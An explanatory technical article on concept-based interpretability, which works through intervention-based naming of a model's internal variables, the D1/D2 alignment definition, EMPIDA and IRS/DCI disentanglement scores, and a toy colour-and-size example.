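# Name transfer: matching human concepts to a model's internal variables by changing the concepts and watching the model

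## What name transfer is and the terms it uses

Name transfer is a way to decide which numbers inside a machine-learning model can be named after human concepts. A *concept* is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as colour, size or temperature. A neural network turns its input, say a photograph of an apple, into a list of unlabelled numbers and computes its answer from that list. Each number is an *internal variable*, and the whole list is the *machine representation*, or M. Someone who wants to explain the network's answers in words has to find out whether the fourth number, for instance, can be called "colour". She changes the colour of the apple, keeps everything else the same, and observes which numbers change. She calls a number "colour" only if it responds to colour alone and in a way she can predict.

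The wish for such names came from a weakness in older explanations. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) illustrates it with a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged "positive". A saliency map, a common tool for explaining classifiers, highlights the pixels that weighed most in the decision, which here are those of the car. The reader still cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness, and so cannot predict its answer for a blue sports car or a red bus. An explanation in concepts would settle that if the names are right. A wrong name arguably does more harm than a missing one. If the variable called "red" also rises for certain blue objects, the explanation will cite redness where there is none.

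### The procedure

Marconato and colleagues compare the person to someone with a set of knobs and a display. Each knob controls one property of whatever the input shows, and the display shows M. Spelled out, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Set every knob to a starting value and note the internal variables.
2. Turn one knob, leave the others alone, and note which internal variables change and in which direction.
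3. Turn the same knob further and check that the change goes on as expected.
4. Put the knob back and repeat with the next one.
5. Give a concept's name to any internal variable that moved with that concept's knob and no other, if its movement was regular enough to anticipate.

The person's notes form a *response table*, which shows which internal variables change when the person turns each knob. Some variables will get no name. A variable that changes with both the colour knob and the size knob blends two concepts, so either name would mislead. A variable that changes with no knob may encode something for which the person has no knob. Two variables can also get the same name, because a model may hold several versions of one concept. Marconato and colleagues consider this harmless, since each version traces back to the same property.

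Real models seldom have controls for setting human concepts directly, so in practice someone collects or constructs inputs annotated with those concepts, feeds them to the model and looks for internal variables that match the annotations. Collecting inputs is very different from constructing them, for a reason that takes some causal vocabulary to explain. If the developers trained the variables on labelled concepts, the variables already have names, but a user still has to check whether they match her own concepts, and a labelled variable can also carry other information. Some methods skip the experiment and ask a language model to guess a variable's name from the cases in which it is active. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried such methods on a car's sensor data, and each method gave the same name to several different channels.

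### Two observers of one input

Behind the procedure lies a picture with two observers. The world contains *generative factors*, G, which are the properties that cause an input whether or not anyone has a word for them. They produce the input X, for instance a photograph. A machine computes M from X. A person looks at the same X and describes it in her own *human vocabulary*, H, the concepts that she uses and has names for. In arrows:

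- G → X → M for the machine
- G → X → H for the person

Names belong to members of H. On this account, communication works when a name can move from a member of H to a member of M and keep its meaning.

Marconato and colleagues keep H separate from G, instead of dropping H and asking whether M matches the world, because G has to contain everything that determines the input, while H contains only what matters to one observer. A colour-blind person, for example, cannot tell certain wavelengths of light apart, although those wavelengths are among the causes of the image. In their other example, biological processes in the apple tree's reproductive cycle make an apple look ripe. Most people know nothing about these processes but notice that the apple is red. The framework treats redness as a feature that observers pick out because evolution and culture have made it useful to them, not as a cause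 of the apple's appearance.

So a model is interpretable to a particular person, and perhaps not to others. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but the patient wouldn't understand it. Concept labels from a public dataset raise the same problem less noticeably, since the word may be familiar but the annotators may have meant something else by it. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define interpretability differently. For them, a function is interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into human terms always gives the same answer as translating the input first and letting the user work out the answer. Any function meets this definition for some translation and some user, so they too treat interpretability as relative.

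A person can only change the world, which means changing the generative factors G, but the names she wants to assign come from her own concepts H. To make an apple "redder" she might change its pigment, the lighting or the digital image, and a model may not respond to all three in the same way. In their simplest case, Marconato and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some generative factors are also concepts the person understands. That seems reasonable for a drawing of a simple shape, because people describe the drawing by the same position, shape and colour that generated it, but it is a much larger assumption for a medical scan.

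H can also be too small. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a "flatworlder" who navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. A model that tracks depth therefore uses a variable the flatworlder has no word for, and she can't name it by changing her two concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider this situation normal and propose coining new words for machine concepts. Name transfer, more conservatively, reuses the names a person already has. If none of them fits a variable, the most it can do is list that variable as unnamed.

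### Intervening and observing

Turning a knob is an *intervention*, and the theory of interventions comes from structural causal models. Such a model describes a system as a set of assignments, one for each variable:

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ)

Here Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents"), Nᵢ for random noise, and fᵢ for the rule that combines them. A simulation of the system starts with the variables that have no causes, then computes each remaining variable after its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s and counts Judea Pearl's work of 2009 among its most influential texts. Pearl writes an intervention as do(property = value), which replaces the assignment for that property with the chosen value and leaves every other assignment unchanged.

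Take a crate of apples, half of them ripe. Ripeness (U = 1) makes an apple both red (X = 1) and sweet (Y = 1), and the unripe ones are green and sour, so the assignments are X ← U and Y ← U. Pick out the red apples and every one is sweet:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1

Now paint the whole crate red. The paint replaces X ← U by X ← 1, but Y ← U still holds, and only half of the red apples are sweet:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2

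*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) presents the same small system with abstract variables instead of apples. If a share p of the cases has U = 1, observing gives 1 and intervening gives p, and the two differ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. In general, without an intervention, the probability of a complete state of the system is the product of the terms p(Xᵢ | Paᵢ), one for each variable. Under do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), the term for Xᵢ drops out, and any state with another value of Xᵢ gets probability zero. In the crate example, the dropped term linked colour to ripeness, so after the painting an apple's colour carries no information about its taste. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls intervening "fundamentally different" from conditioning on an observation.

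A variable can match a concept's annotations without responding to the concept, and then it does not deserve the concept's name. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs from Switzerland, which may come to associate its "cow" concept with mountains. Suppose that one internal variable responds only to mountains. If nearly every cow in the collection stands in front of a mountain and the other pictures show neither, that variable will match the annotation "cow" almost perfectly, and someone who compares annotations with variables will name it "cow". But removing the cow from a picture while keeping the mountain does not change the variable. Constructed inputs are more useful than collected ones because they can reveal this kind of error. The two-observer picture allows for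 such cases by giving the generative factors common causes, written C (here, the place where the photographer stood), so factors may occur together in the data even when neither affects the other.

### Which variables need names

A *concept-based model* first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Its designers reserve part of M for interpretable concepts. The last step computes the answer from that part alone and is *simulatable*, meaning simple enough for a person to predict its output from its input in her head. It is usually a weighted sum. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) writes the score of class y as the sum over concepts j of w_yj · z_j, where z_j is how strongly concept j is active and w_yj is its weight for that class. The explanation is the list of weights and activations. If redness has weight 2 for the class "ripe" and an activation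 of 0.9, it adds 1.8 to the score. Only the reserved variables need names, though the rest of M may help to reconstruct the input.

A *concept explainer* analyzes a trained model that wasn't built around concepts. From the model's existing variables M, such as the activity of the neurons in one layer, it extracts a second list of variables, Ĥ, to represent human concepts, and estimates how much each contributed to the model's answer. TCAV, a well-known explainer, does this with one linear classifier per concept, which users first train on annotated data. The concept names apply to the variables in Ĥ, and M itself need not be understandable.

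Both designs have drawbacks. Parisini and colleagues point out that a concept-based model loses accuracy when its designers leave out a concept the task depends on. Designers can let extra information bypass the named concepts, but then part of the answer comes from unnamed variables. An explainer applied afterwards may give an account that doesn't match what the model computes.

### Whether the name fits and whether the explanation is true of the model

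*Concept alignment* is the condition under which names transfer. It requires each named variable to depend on only one concept, and in a simple way. In AI, "alignment" is better known as the term for making systems share human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, distinguish the two and argue that people and machines have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align values. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses "alignment" for the process of matching a model's concepts to a person's, while Marconato and colleagues use it for the condition that a successful match satisfies.

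An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model does. For a concept explainer, alignment concerns the relation between the person's H and the extracted Ĥ, while faithfulness concerns the relation between Ĥ and the model's own M. Either can fail without the other. An explainer may have a "redness" variable that follows redness exactly, but the explanation is false if the model's decision depends on shape, not redness. Or the explainer may extract exactly the quantity that drives the decision, but "redness" is the wrong name for it because it mixes redness with the brightness of the background. In a concept-based model, only alignment can fail, because the score depends on the input only through the named variables, which makes the list of weights and activations faithful by construction.

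If one could translate from M to Ĥ and back without loss, an explanation in terms of Ĥ would keep everything the model used. Alignment can reduce the number of annotated examples needed to find such a translation. Marconato and colleagues consider a case with ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts in which a lossless translation exists but M is not aligned. Finding it could take up to 2^ℓ annotated examples. If M is aligned, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because a single intervention on each concept is enough to find its variable. For ten concepts, that is about ten examples instead of about a thousand.

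### Origin of the idea

The idea began in 2022 with *GlanceNets*, which defined interpretability as alignment between a model's variables and the generative factors, and used the factors that people understand as a stand-in for the user's concepts. The paper also introduced a concept-based model designed for this alignment and reported experiments in which it was better aligned than its competitors at similar accuracy. A year later, the same three researchers added the human observer to the mathematics by replacing the stand-in with H. They also allowed for noise in the relation between concepts and internal variables, and extended the definition to concepts that people group together or that cause one another, which connects it to causal abstraction. By this new standard, they criticized their earlier model for aiming at the generative factors instead of a particular person's vocabulary.

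The journal version of the 2023 work, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (*Entropy*, 2023), is theoretical and includes the statement that "no new data were created or analyzed". It contains definitions, proofs and worked examples, but no experiment in which a person turns a knob and names a variable, so it doesn't show whether people can do this with real models.

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce what the framework requires. Barbiero and colleagues list it among earlier definitions that need more structural assumptions than their own. Fokkema and colleagues object that interventions require control over the process that generates the data. They instead learn the match between internal variables and concepts from a small number of labelled examples. Their guarantee assumes that another method has already recovered the true generative factors, up to their order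 and a separate transformation of each, and that the person's concepts correspond to those factors in the same way. Their approach avoids the work of intervening, but it assumes much of what the interventions were meant to find out.

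## An object whose colour and size vary independently

A drawing of a single object is enough to show how naming works and how it goes wrong. Let colour c run from 0 (blue) to 1 (red) and size s from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). A model turns the drawing into four internal variables:

- V1 = 1 − c
- V2 = 2s + 1
- V3 = c + s
- V4 = (c − 0.5)²

The person who wants to name the variables doesn't know these formulas. She has a colour knob, a size knob and a display with four numbers.

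Colour and size vary independently here in the sense that changing one does not change the other. They may still go together in a collection of drawings. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) give the example of objects from 3D printers that can print certain shapes only in some colours. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* uses the term "disentangled" for factors that one can change separately and writes the condition as

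p(Gᵢ | C, do(other factors = any values)) = p(Gᵢ | C)

This means that, given the common causes C, setting the other factors does not change the probabilities for Gᵢ. The condition concerns the world, whereas disentanglement in the glossary's sense is a separate condition on the model M, which requires each internal variable to carry information about at most one factor.

### The response table

She starts with a small blue object, turns the colour knob to 0.5 and then to 1, puts it back, and does the same with size. The display shows these numbers:

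| Colour c | Size s | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

Her response table condenses them:

| Knob | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 0 to 1 | falls | no change | rises | falls, then rises |
| Size, 0 to 1 | no change | rises | rises | no change |

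V1 gets the name "colour" and V2 the name "size". V1's scale is reversed, so a reading of 0.9 means a colour of 0.1, and V2 uses a different scale, so a reading of 2 means a size of 0.5. These differences matter little, because she can convert the readings in her head.

V3 gets no name because it is 0.5 both for a small object halfway between blue and red and for a medium-sized blue one. If an explanation includes V3 = 0.5, the reader can't tell whether the model detected the intermediate colour or the medium size.

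V4 is the variable she is most likely to misread. If she had changed the colour setting straight from 0 to 1, she would have read 0.25 both times and concluded that V4 does not depend on colour. If she had stopped at 0.6, she would have seen V4 fall from 0.25 to 0.01 and might have called it "colour". All three readings together show that V4 does depend on colour, first falling and then rising as the setting increases.

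So she has to try several values, and no fixed number of them is enough for every variable. For example, the variable c + 0.05 · sin(20πc), with the sine in radians, equals c exactly at c = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, because the sine is zero there. Between those settings it repeatedly rises and falls. Trying several values can therefore reveal that a variable is irregular, but it can't prove that one is regular unless she has some reason to expect smooth responses.

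The effect of turning one knob can also depend on where the other is set. Suppose the model had a fifth variable, V5 = c · s, and she started from a large blue object (c = 0, s = 1). Turning up colour raises V5 steadily from 0 to 1. When she puts colour back to 0 and turns the size knob, V5 stays at 0, so her table shows that V5 responds regularly to colour and not at all to size. But with a red object (c = 1), V5 would have followed size exactly. To catch this, she has to repeat the size test at several colours and the colour test at several sizes.

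With 11 settings per knob, covering every combination takes 121 drawings for two knobs and about 26 billion for ten. The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* acknowledges that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. In their published replies to the paper's reviewers, the three researchers call the naming procedure "purely hypothetical" and do not expect anyone to carry it out in full. They propose measuring alignment instead, a mathematical property under which the procedure would succeed.

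### The definition of alignment

The definition (Definition 6 in the 2023 paper) starts with the generative factors G and picks out a subset I, the factors that the person understands. In the drawing these are colour and size. It also picks out a subset J of the internal variables, the ones that are supposed to get names. The representation is aligned if every variable j in J has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

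Here π(j) is the factor that belongs to variable j, μⱼ is the rule that turns this factor into the variable's value, and Nⱼ is random noise independent of the other quantities. Two conditions apply.

**D1.** The map π is surjective, meaning every factor in I belongs to at least one variable. Mⱼ stays the same as long as G_π(j) keeps its value, even if someone forcibly changes all the other factors.

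**D2.** On average over the noise, μⱼ is monotonic. Either

E[μⱼ(g, Nⱼ)] < E[μⱼ(g′, Nⱼ)] for every pair of values g < g′

or the same holds with > in place of <. E stands for the average.

Let π(1) be colour and π(2) be size, with the rules μ₁(x) = 1 − x and μ₂(x) = 2x + 1. V1 and V2 each depend only on their own factor, both factors have a variable, and μ₁ is strictly decreasing while μ₂ is strictly increasing. The representation is therefore aligned if J contains exactly V1 and V2.

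Adding V3 to J breaks D1, whichever factor π assigns to V3. When colour stays at 0.5 and size goes from 0 to 1, V3 goes from 0.5 to 1.5. Changing colour from 0 to 1 while size stays fixed moves V3 just as far. V5 also fails D1, because D1 covers every position of the other knobs, not only the one where the person started. V4 meets D1, with colour as its factor, but fails D2.

D1 makes no exception for factors outside I. If a variable blends colour with a property of the drawing software that the person has never heard of, it fails D1 just as V3 does, because she would see it change while colour and size stayed fixed.

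D2 is meant to let her predict what turning the knob will do. Copying a factor, rescaling it or listing the factors in a different order clearly preserves meaning, and all three are monotonic. The 2023 paper presents monotonicity as a cautious extension of these cases to curved relationships.

The noise term is there because what a model learns is seldom exact. V1 might be 1 − c + N, where N averages zero. She may then turn colour up slightly and see V1 go up as well, but averaged over many drawings, V1 falls as colour increases.

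D2 constrains only this average, not the noise. The variable 0.01 · (1 − c) + N, with N anywhere between −1 and 1, satisfies both conditions, although nobody would recognise colour in it from a few readings. The definition determines whether a name would be correct in principle, but not how many drawings a person would need to discover it.

### PIDA and EMPIDA

D1 is all or nothing, so it helps to have a number for how badly a variable violates it. Suter and colleagues supply one with their *post-interventional disagreement*, or PIDA. The idea is to hold one factor in place and see how far the others can still push the variable. For factor Gᵢ and variable Mⱼ, in the notation of the 2023 paper,

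PIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ | gᵢ, g₋ᵢ) = d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G₋ᵢ = g₋ᵢ)) )

G₋ᵢ stands for all factors except Gᵢ, and d measures how different two distributions are. The first distribution comes from setting Gᵢ and letting everything else vary as usual. The second comes from setting Gᵢ to the same value and also setting the other factors to particular values. If Mⱼ depends only on Gᵢ, setting the other factors has no effect and PIDA is zero.

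EMPIDA turns this into one number per pair of factor and variable:

EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = average over gᵢ of the largest PIDA that any choice of g₋ᵢ can produce

For the drawing, let d be the difference between the two means, as Suter and colleagues define it. Suppose colours and sizes are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so both average 0.5.

When colour is held at c, V1 equals 1 − c whatever the size. Forcing the size to any value does not change V1, so the disagreement is zero for every c and every size, and EMPIDA(colour, V1) = 0.

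Although holding colour protects V1 completely, holding size does not protect it at all, because colour still varies freely. With size held, V1 averages 0.5. Forcing colour to c′ makes V1 equal to 1 − c′, so the disagreement is |c′ − 0.5|. For every size, this is largest when c′ is 0 or 1, where it equals 0.5, so EMPIDA(size, V1) = 0.5.

V3 has no such protector. With colour held at 0.2, V3 averages 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Forcing the size to 1 moves it to 1.2, and forcing the size to 0 moves it to 0.2. The disagreement is 0.5 in both cases, and the same holds at any other colour, so EMPIDA(colour, V3) = 0.5. V3 depends on colour and size in the same way, so EMPIDA(size, V3) = 0.5 too.

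The same calculation for all four variables gives:

| Variable | EMPIDA with colour held | EMPIDA with size held | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| V2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The last column leads to the paper's definition of disentanglement for a representation. For each variable, take the factor that protects it best. Then take the variable that comes off worst. M is disentangled with respect to G if and only if the result is exactly zero:

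maxⱼ minᵢ EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = 0

With V3 in the set the result is 0.5. Without V3 it is 0, so V1, V2 and V4 together form a disentangled representation.

Both distributions in PIDA involve interventions, which matters whenever factors are correlated. Suppose bigger objects are always redder, with c = s in every drawing. V3 then equals 2c, and comparing it only with the colour annotations would show a perfect match. But setting the colour to 0.2 by intervention doesn't change the distribution of sizes, so V3 still averages 0.7 and the disagreement is still 0.5. All the numbers in the table stay the same.

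PIDA also depends on the choice of d. Take a variable c + s · N, where N is noise that averages zero. Its mean is always equal to the colour c, but its values spread more widely for larger objects. If d is the difference between means, PIDA is zero when colour is held fixed, even though the variable carries information about size and violates D1. Marconato and colleagues therefore let d be any divergence, including those that compare whole distributions.

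The size of EMPIDA is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, it depends on units, so dividing V3 by 100 would reduce its score from 0.5 to 0.005 even though V3 would be just as much of a mixture. Second, it averages over the values of the factor held fixed. Consider a variable that equals 1 − c for most colours but 1 − c + s for the reddest tenth. Its EMPIDA with colour held fixed is only 0.05, though within that tenth it mixes in size as much as V3 does. Neither problem affects the definition, which only requires checking whether EMPIDA is exactly zero. Scoring real models requires interpreting nonzero values, as discussed with the image benchmarks.

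### Why disentanglement is not enough for a name

Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper shows that, if the noise terms are independent, D1 holds if and only if the named variables are disentangled with respect to the factors the person understands. Alignment would then be disentanglement plus D2.

V4 shows why D2 is needed. It depends only on colour, so it is as disentangled as V1. But V4 equals 0.16 both at c = 0.1 (nearly blue) and at c = 0.9 (nearly red). If an explanation called V4 "colour" and gave its value as 0.16, the reader couldn't tell which of these colours the object was. She also couldn't predict the effect of making the object redder without knowing whether c was above or below 0.5.

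A variable can be just as confusing without losing any information. For example, it could equal c below the middle of the colour scale and 1.5 − c from the middle upwards, which reverses the upper half. Each value belongs to exactly one colour, but as the object goes from blue to red, the variable rises from 0 towards 0.5, jumps to 1 and falls back to 0.5. A person could learn this rule, but not one that cut the scale into a thousand pieces and put them in random order, even though the variable would still be perfectly disentangled.

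V4 could still get a name, depending on the vocabulary and the drawings. A person might have a concept for how far a colour lies from the middle of the scale, which is |c − 0.5|. V4 is the square of that distance and always rises with it, so it could take that concept's name. Or the drawings might contain only objects with colours between 0.5 and 1. Over that range V4 rises steadily from 0 to 0.25 and behaves like any other colour variable. The 2023 paper allows for this second case, since it suggests restricting the definition to values that can occur in the explanations. A name transferred on this basis is safe only if no blue objects appear.

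### A gap in Proposition 1

D1 requires that each variable depend on a single factor and, through the word "surjective", that every factor the person understands have a variable. Disentanglement, as the paper defines it, covers only the first requirement.

A small counterexample shows this. It has only two named variables, V1 = 1 − c and V6 = 3c, and both depend only on colour. Neither changes while colour is held fixed, so EMPIDA(colour, V1) and EMPIDA(colour, V6) are both zero. The maximum over the two variables is therefore zero, and the representation is disentangled. To satisfy D1, both variables would have to be assigned to colour. V6 cannot be assigned to size, because changing colour from 0 to 1 with size held fixed changes V6 from 0 to 3. This leaves no variable for size, so π is not surjective and D1 fails. The example contradicts the proposition, which rules out a disentangled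 representation that fails D1.

The proof does not cover this case. Its first half correctly derives disentanglement from D1. If each variable depends only on its own factor, holding that factor fixed makes the two distributions in PIDA identical. The second half assumes disentanglement and supposes that some variable depends on two or more factors. This leads to a contradiction, because whichever of those factors is held fixed, another can still change the variable. This shows that no variable mixes factors, but nothing in the proof shows that every factor has a variable. The journal version has the same proof, and none of the three reviewers' published reports mentions this gap.

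Earlier papers treat the two demands as separate. Suter and colleagues want learned variables to represent the information in the factors and also to be insulated from the other factors, and PIDA measures the insulation. The 2022 definition by Marconato and colleagues starts from the factors and gives each factor the person understands its own variable. V1 and V6 would fail this definition because neither stays fixed whenever size does. The 2023 definition starts from the variables instead, and keeps the demand that no factor be left out only through the word "surjective".

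One can repair the proposition by adding a second test with the roles of factors and variables exchanged:

maxᵢ minⱼ EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = 0

This test checks, for each factor, whether holding it fixed fully protects some variable. With V1 and V6, the best result from holding size fixed is 0.5, so the test fails, as it should. With V1 and V2, the result is zero.

A variable that always equals 7 still passes both tests. D1 accepts it as the variable for size because it doesn't change when colour does. Only D2 rejects it, because a constant neither rises nor falls. D1 alone therefore ensures that every factor has a variable assigned to it, but D2 is needed to ensure that the variable carries any information about the factor.

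The gap barely weakens the paper's larger argument. The paper's main claim about disentanglement is that it falls short of alignment, and the counterexample further supports that claim. The practical risk is that someone will see a perfect disentanglement score and conclude that all her concepts have counterparts in the model. The score is perfect for V1 and V6, even though half of her concepts have no counterpart.

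One could also argue for dropping the demand. A model that sorts drawings by colour doesn't need size, so the right explanation leaves size out. Marconato and colleagues say that concepts which don't appear in the explanations need not be aligned. To allow for this, we can let I contain only the concepts that matter for the task. If I contains colour alone, V1 and V6 satisfy both D1 and D2. But somebody has to decide before the test which concepts matter, and a person trying to find out what a model uses may not know.

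### What D2 assumes about values

D2 refers to larger and smaller values, so it needs values that can be ordered. Sizes can be ordered, but colours can be ordered here only because the example puts them on a scale from blue to red.

Suppose the object also has a shape, which can be a square, an ellipse or a heart, and the model has a variable that has the value 0.2 for squares, 0.9 for ellipses and 0.5 for hearts. Whether the variable is monotonic depends on how the shapes are ordered. It always rises in the order square, heart, ellipse, always falls in alphabetical order (ellipse, heart, square), and rises and then falls in the order square, ellipse, heart. Any variable with three different values is monotonic in some order, so the monotonicity condition either depends on an arbitrary choice of order or, if any order is allowed, excludes nothing.

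A common way to code categories is *one-hot*, which uses one variable that is 1 for squares and 0 otherwise, and similar variables for ellipses and hearts. People find this easy to read, but it fails D2 as written. The variable for squares is 0 for both ellipses and hearts, and D2's strict inequality forbids ties whatever the order.

Treating "square", "ellipse" and "heart" as three yes-or-no concepts would give each one an order, from no to yes. For a concept with only two values, D2 only requires that the average reading differ between them. But the three concepts would not vary independently, as the example assumes, because changing a heart into a square changes both "heart" and "square". *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* matches one-hot variables to the category as a block, a method that the heated metal will also need.

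Angles cause a related problem. Suter and colleagues mention that a model may describe an angle θ by two variables, cos θ and sin θ. If colour were a position on a colour wheel, both variables would depend on colour alone, but neither would be monotonic over a full turn. The two together identify the colour exactly, but a test of one variable at a time cannot detect this.

For ordered values too, being monotonic is different from being predictable. The variable c⁵⁰ always rises with colour, but it is practically zero at c = 0.5, about 0.005 at 0.9, about 0.08 at 0.95, and 1 at 1. On a display with one decimal place, the person would see 0.0 until the object was almost completely red. Conversely, D2 rejects a variable that is 0 for every colour below the middle and 1 from the middle upwards, because 0.6 and 0.7 get the same reading, although the person would have no difficulty with it and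 would probably call it "reddish". The 2022 definition permits relaxing monotonicity for particular applications, and the 2023 definition permits tightening it.

The definition also allows harmless copies of a concept. If the named variables are V1, V2 and V6, then V1 and V6 both go with colour and V2 goes with size. D1 and D2 then hold, so V1 and V6 both get the name "colour".

Two variables that both encode colour can still make an explanation awkward to read. Suppose a concept-based model computes the score for one class as 2 · V1 + V6. Both weights are positive, and the explanation lists "colour" twice. But as the object's colour c goes from 0 (blue) to 1 (red), V1 = 1 − c falls and V6 = 3c rises. The score is 2(1 − c) + 3c = 2 + c, so going from blue to red lowers it by 2 through V1 and raises it by 3 through V6, a net gain of 1. To tell how colour affects the score, the reader has to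 know which direction each variable moves and add up their effects.

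## Measuring the match on images with known properties

A person can fill in the response table by hand for four variables and two knobs, but a trained model requires a computer. The computer runs the model on thousands of inputs with known properties and calculates how closely each internal variable follows each property. This works only if the properties vary separately in the inputs. Otherwise, several variables may follow the same property equally well, with no basis for choosing among them.

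Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with recordings from a car. Their method, CausalBridge, infers from the measurements which data channels influence which others, and a language model then names each channel from its place in that network. On one straight drive, the speed channels had pairwise correlations of +1.00, and the language model gave two of the three unnamed ones the same name. A better language model would hardly have helped, since the recording contained nothing to distinguish the channels. If the channels came from different wheels, a bend in the road might have distinguished them, because a car's outer wheels turn faster than its inner ones in a bend.

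### Images in every combination

Researchers avoid the problem by generating their own images. Each image in dSprites, a standard collection, shows a white shape on a black background. The collection has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and it includes every combination once, for a total of 737,280 images. To change only the size, a program looks up the image with the new size and the same four other properties.

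All combinations of properties are equally common, so no property predicts another, and observing a property gives the same result as intervening on it. For example, the average reading over all images of hearts equals the average under do(shape = heart).

The program can often correct for properties that tend to occur together. For example, a collection of 100 drawings might contain 40 that are small and blue, 10 large and blue, 10 small and red, and 40 large and red. The mixed variable V3 = c + s averages 0.2 over the blue drawings, because most of them are small. Suter and colleagues correct for this by averaging V3 over the blue drawings of each size, then weighting each average by that size's share of the whole collection. Half the drawings are small and half are large, so V3 averages 0.5 under do(colour = blue).

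The correction works only if the collection includes some drawings of every combination. If it has no large blue objects, for example, no weighting can make up for their absence. The straight drive had the same problem because the speeds always changed together.

### The interventional robustness score

The *interventional robustness score*, or IRS, turns EMPIDA (how far the other factors can push a variable while one stays in place) into a score that doesn't depend on the variable's units. On a complete collection such as dSprites, a program can calculate it like this:

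1. Sort the images into groups that share one value of a factor, for instance all images with the same colour.
2. In each group, average the variable's readings and find the reading furthest from that average.
3. Average these largest distances over the groups. This gives EMPIDA.
4. Divide by the largest distance between any reading in the whole collection and the overall average, and subtract the result from 1.

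The program does this for every factor and keeps the variable's highest score. It then averages these scores over the variables to get a score for the whole model.

V1 = 1 − c never changes while colour is fixed, so it scores 1. V3 averages 1 overall and ranges from 0 to 2, so its largest distance from the average is 1. Holding colour fixed leaves a distance of 0.5, so V3 scores 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. Dividing V3 by 100 no longer makes it look like a better match, because both distances shrink by the same factor.

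The score still averages over the groups, so it keeps EMPIDA's other weakness. The variable that mixes in size only for the reddest tenth of colours has a largest overall distance of 0.55, so it scores 1 − 0.05/0.55 = 0.91. Someone who looks only at this score could easily accept the variable as "colour", but the separate distances from step 2 would show that the name fails for red objects.

Suter and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the number of images, but each new property multiplies that number. Adding a colour property with ten values to dSprites would increase it from 737,280 images to more than seven million.

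### Linear DCI

IRS starts from a factor and examines what happens to the variables. DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, goes the other way and tries to work out the factors from the variables. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* discusses a linear version:

1. Collect annotated images and rescale all readings and factor values to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each factor, find the weighted sum of the variables that predicts it best, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty, known as L1, makes the regression *sparse*, meaning that it sets the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero.
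3. Put the absolute weights into a matrix B, with a row for each variable and a column for each factor.
4. Check whether each row has its weight in one column or spreads it over several.

A common measure of the spread is entropy. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) spells out the formula. For variable j and n factors, it is

pⱼᵢ = Bⱼᵢ / (sum of row j)

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pⱼᵢ · logₙ pⱼᵢ

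With two factors, a row scores 1 if all its weight is in one column, 0 if the weight is split evenly, and 0.53 if it is split 90–10. The model's disentanglement score is an average of these values in which variables with more total weight count for more (*LatentVerse*, 2026).

The linear version can test both parts of alignment because a weighted sum can't follow arbitrary curves. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* argues that D1 (one factor per variable) and D2 (a monotonic response) both hold if the linear version predicts the factors accurately and each variable helps predict only one of them. The paper also acknowledges that D1 and D2 can hold even when the linear prediction is inaccurate. For example, if colours c are evenly spread, the variable c³ always rises with colour, but a straight line from c³ to c accounts for only 84% of the variation in colour.

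A model can get a perfect score even if one of its named variables mixes two properties. Suppose the named variables are V1, V2 and V3, and V3 mixes colour and size. The regression predicts colour from V1 and size from V2, and the penalty sets both of V3's weights to zero. V3's row is then empty and doesn't count towards the average, so the score is still perfect.

Without V1, the result is stranger. After rescaling, V2 equals s and V3 equals (c + s)/2, so the regression recovers size as V2 and colour as 2 · V3 − V2. With a very light penalty, the absolute weights are:

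| Variable | Weight for colour | Weight for size | Dⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

V2 depends only on size, but it gets the lowest possible score because the regression must also use it to subtract size from V3. V3, a mixture, gets the highest score. The weights measure how useful a variable is for working out a factor, and that can differ from what makes the variable change.

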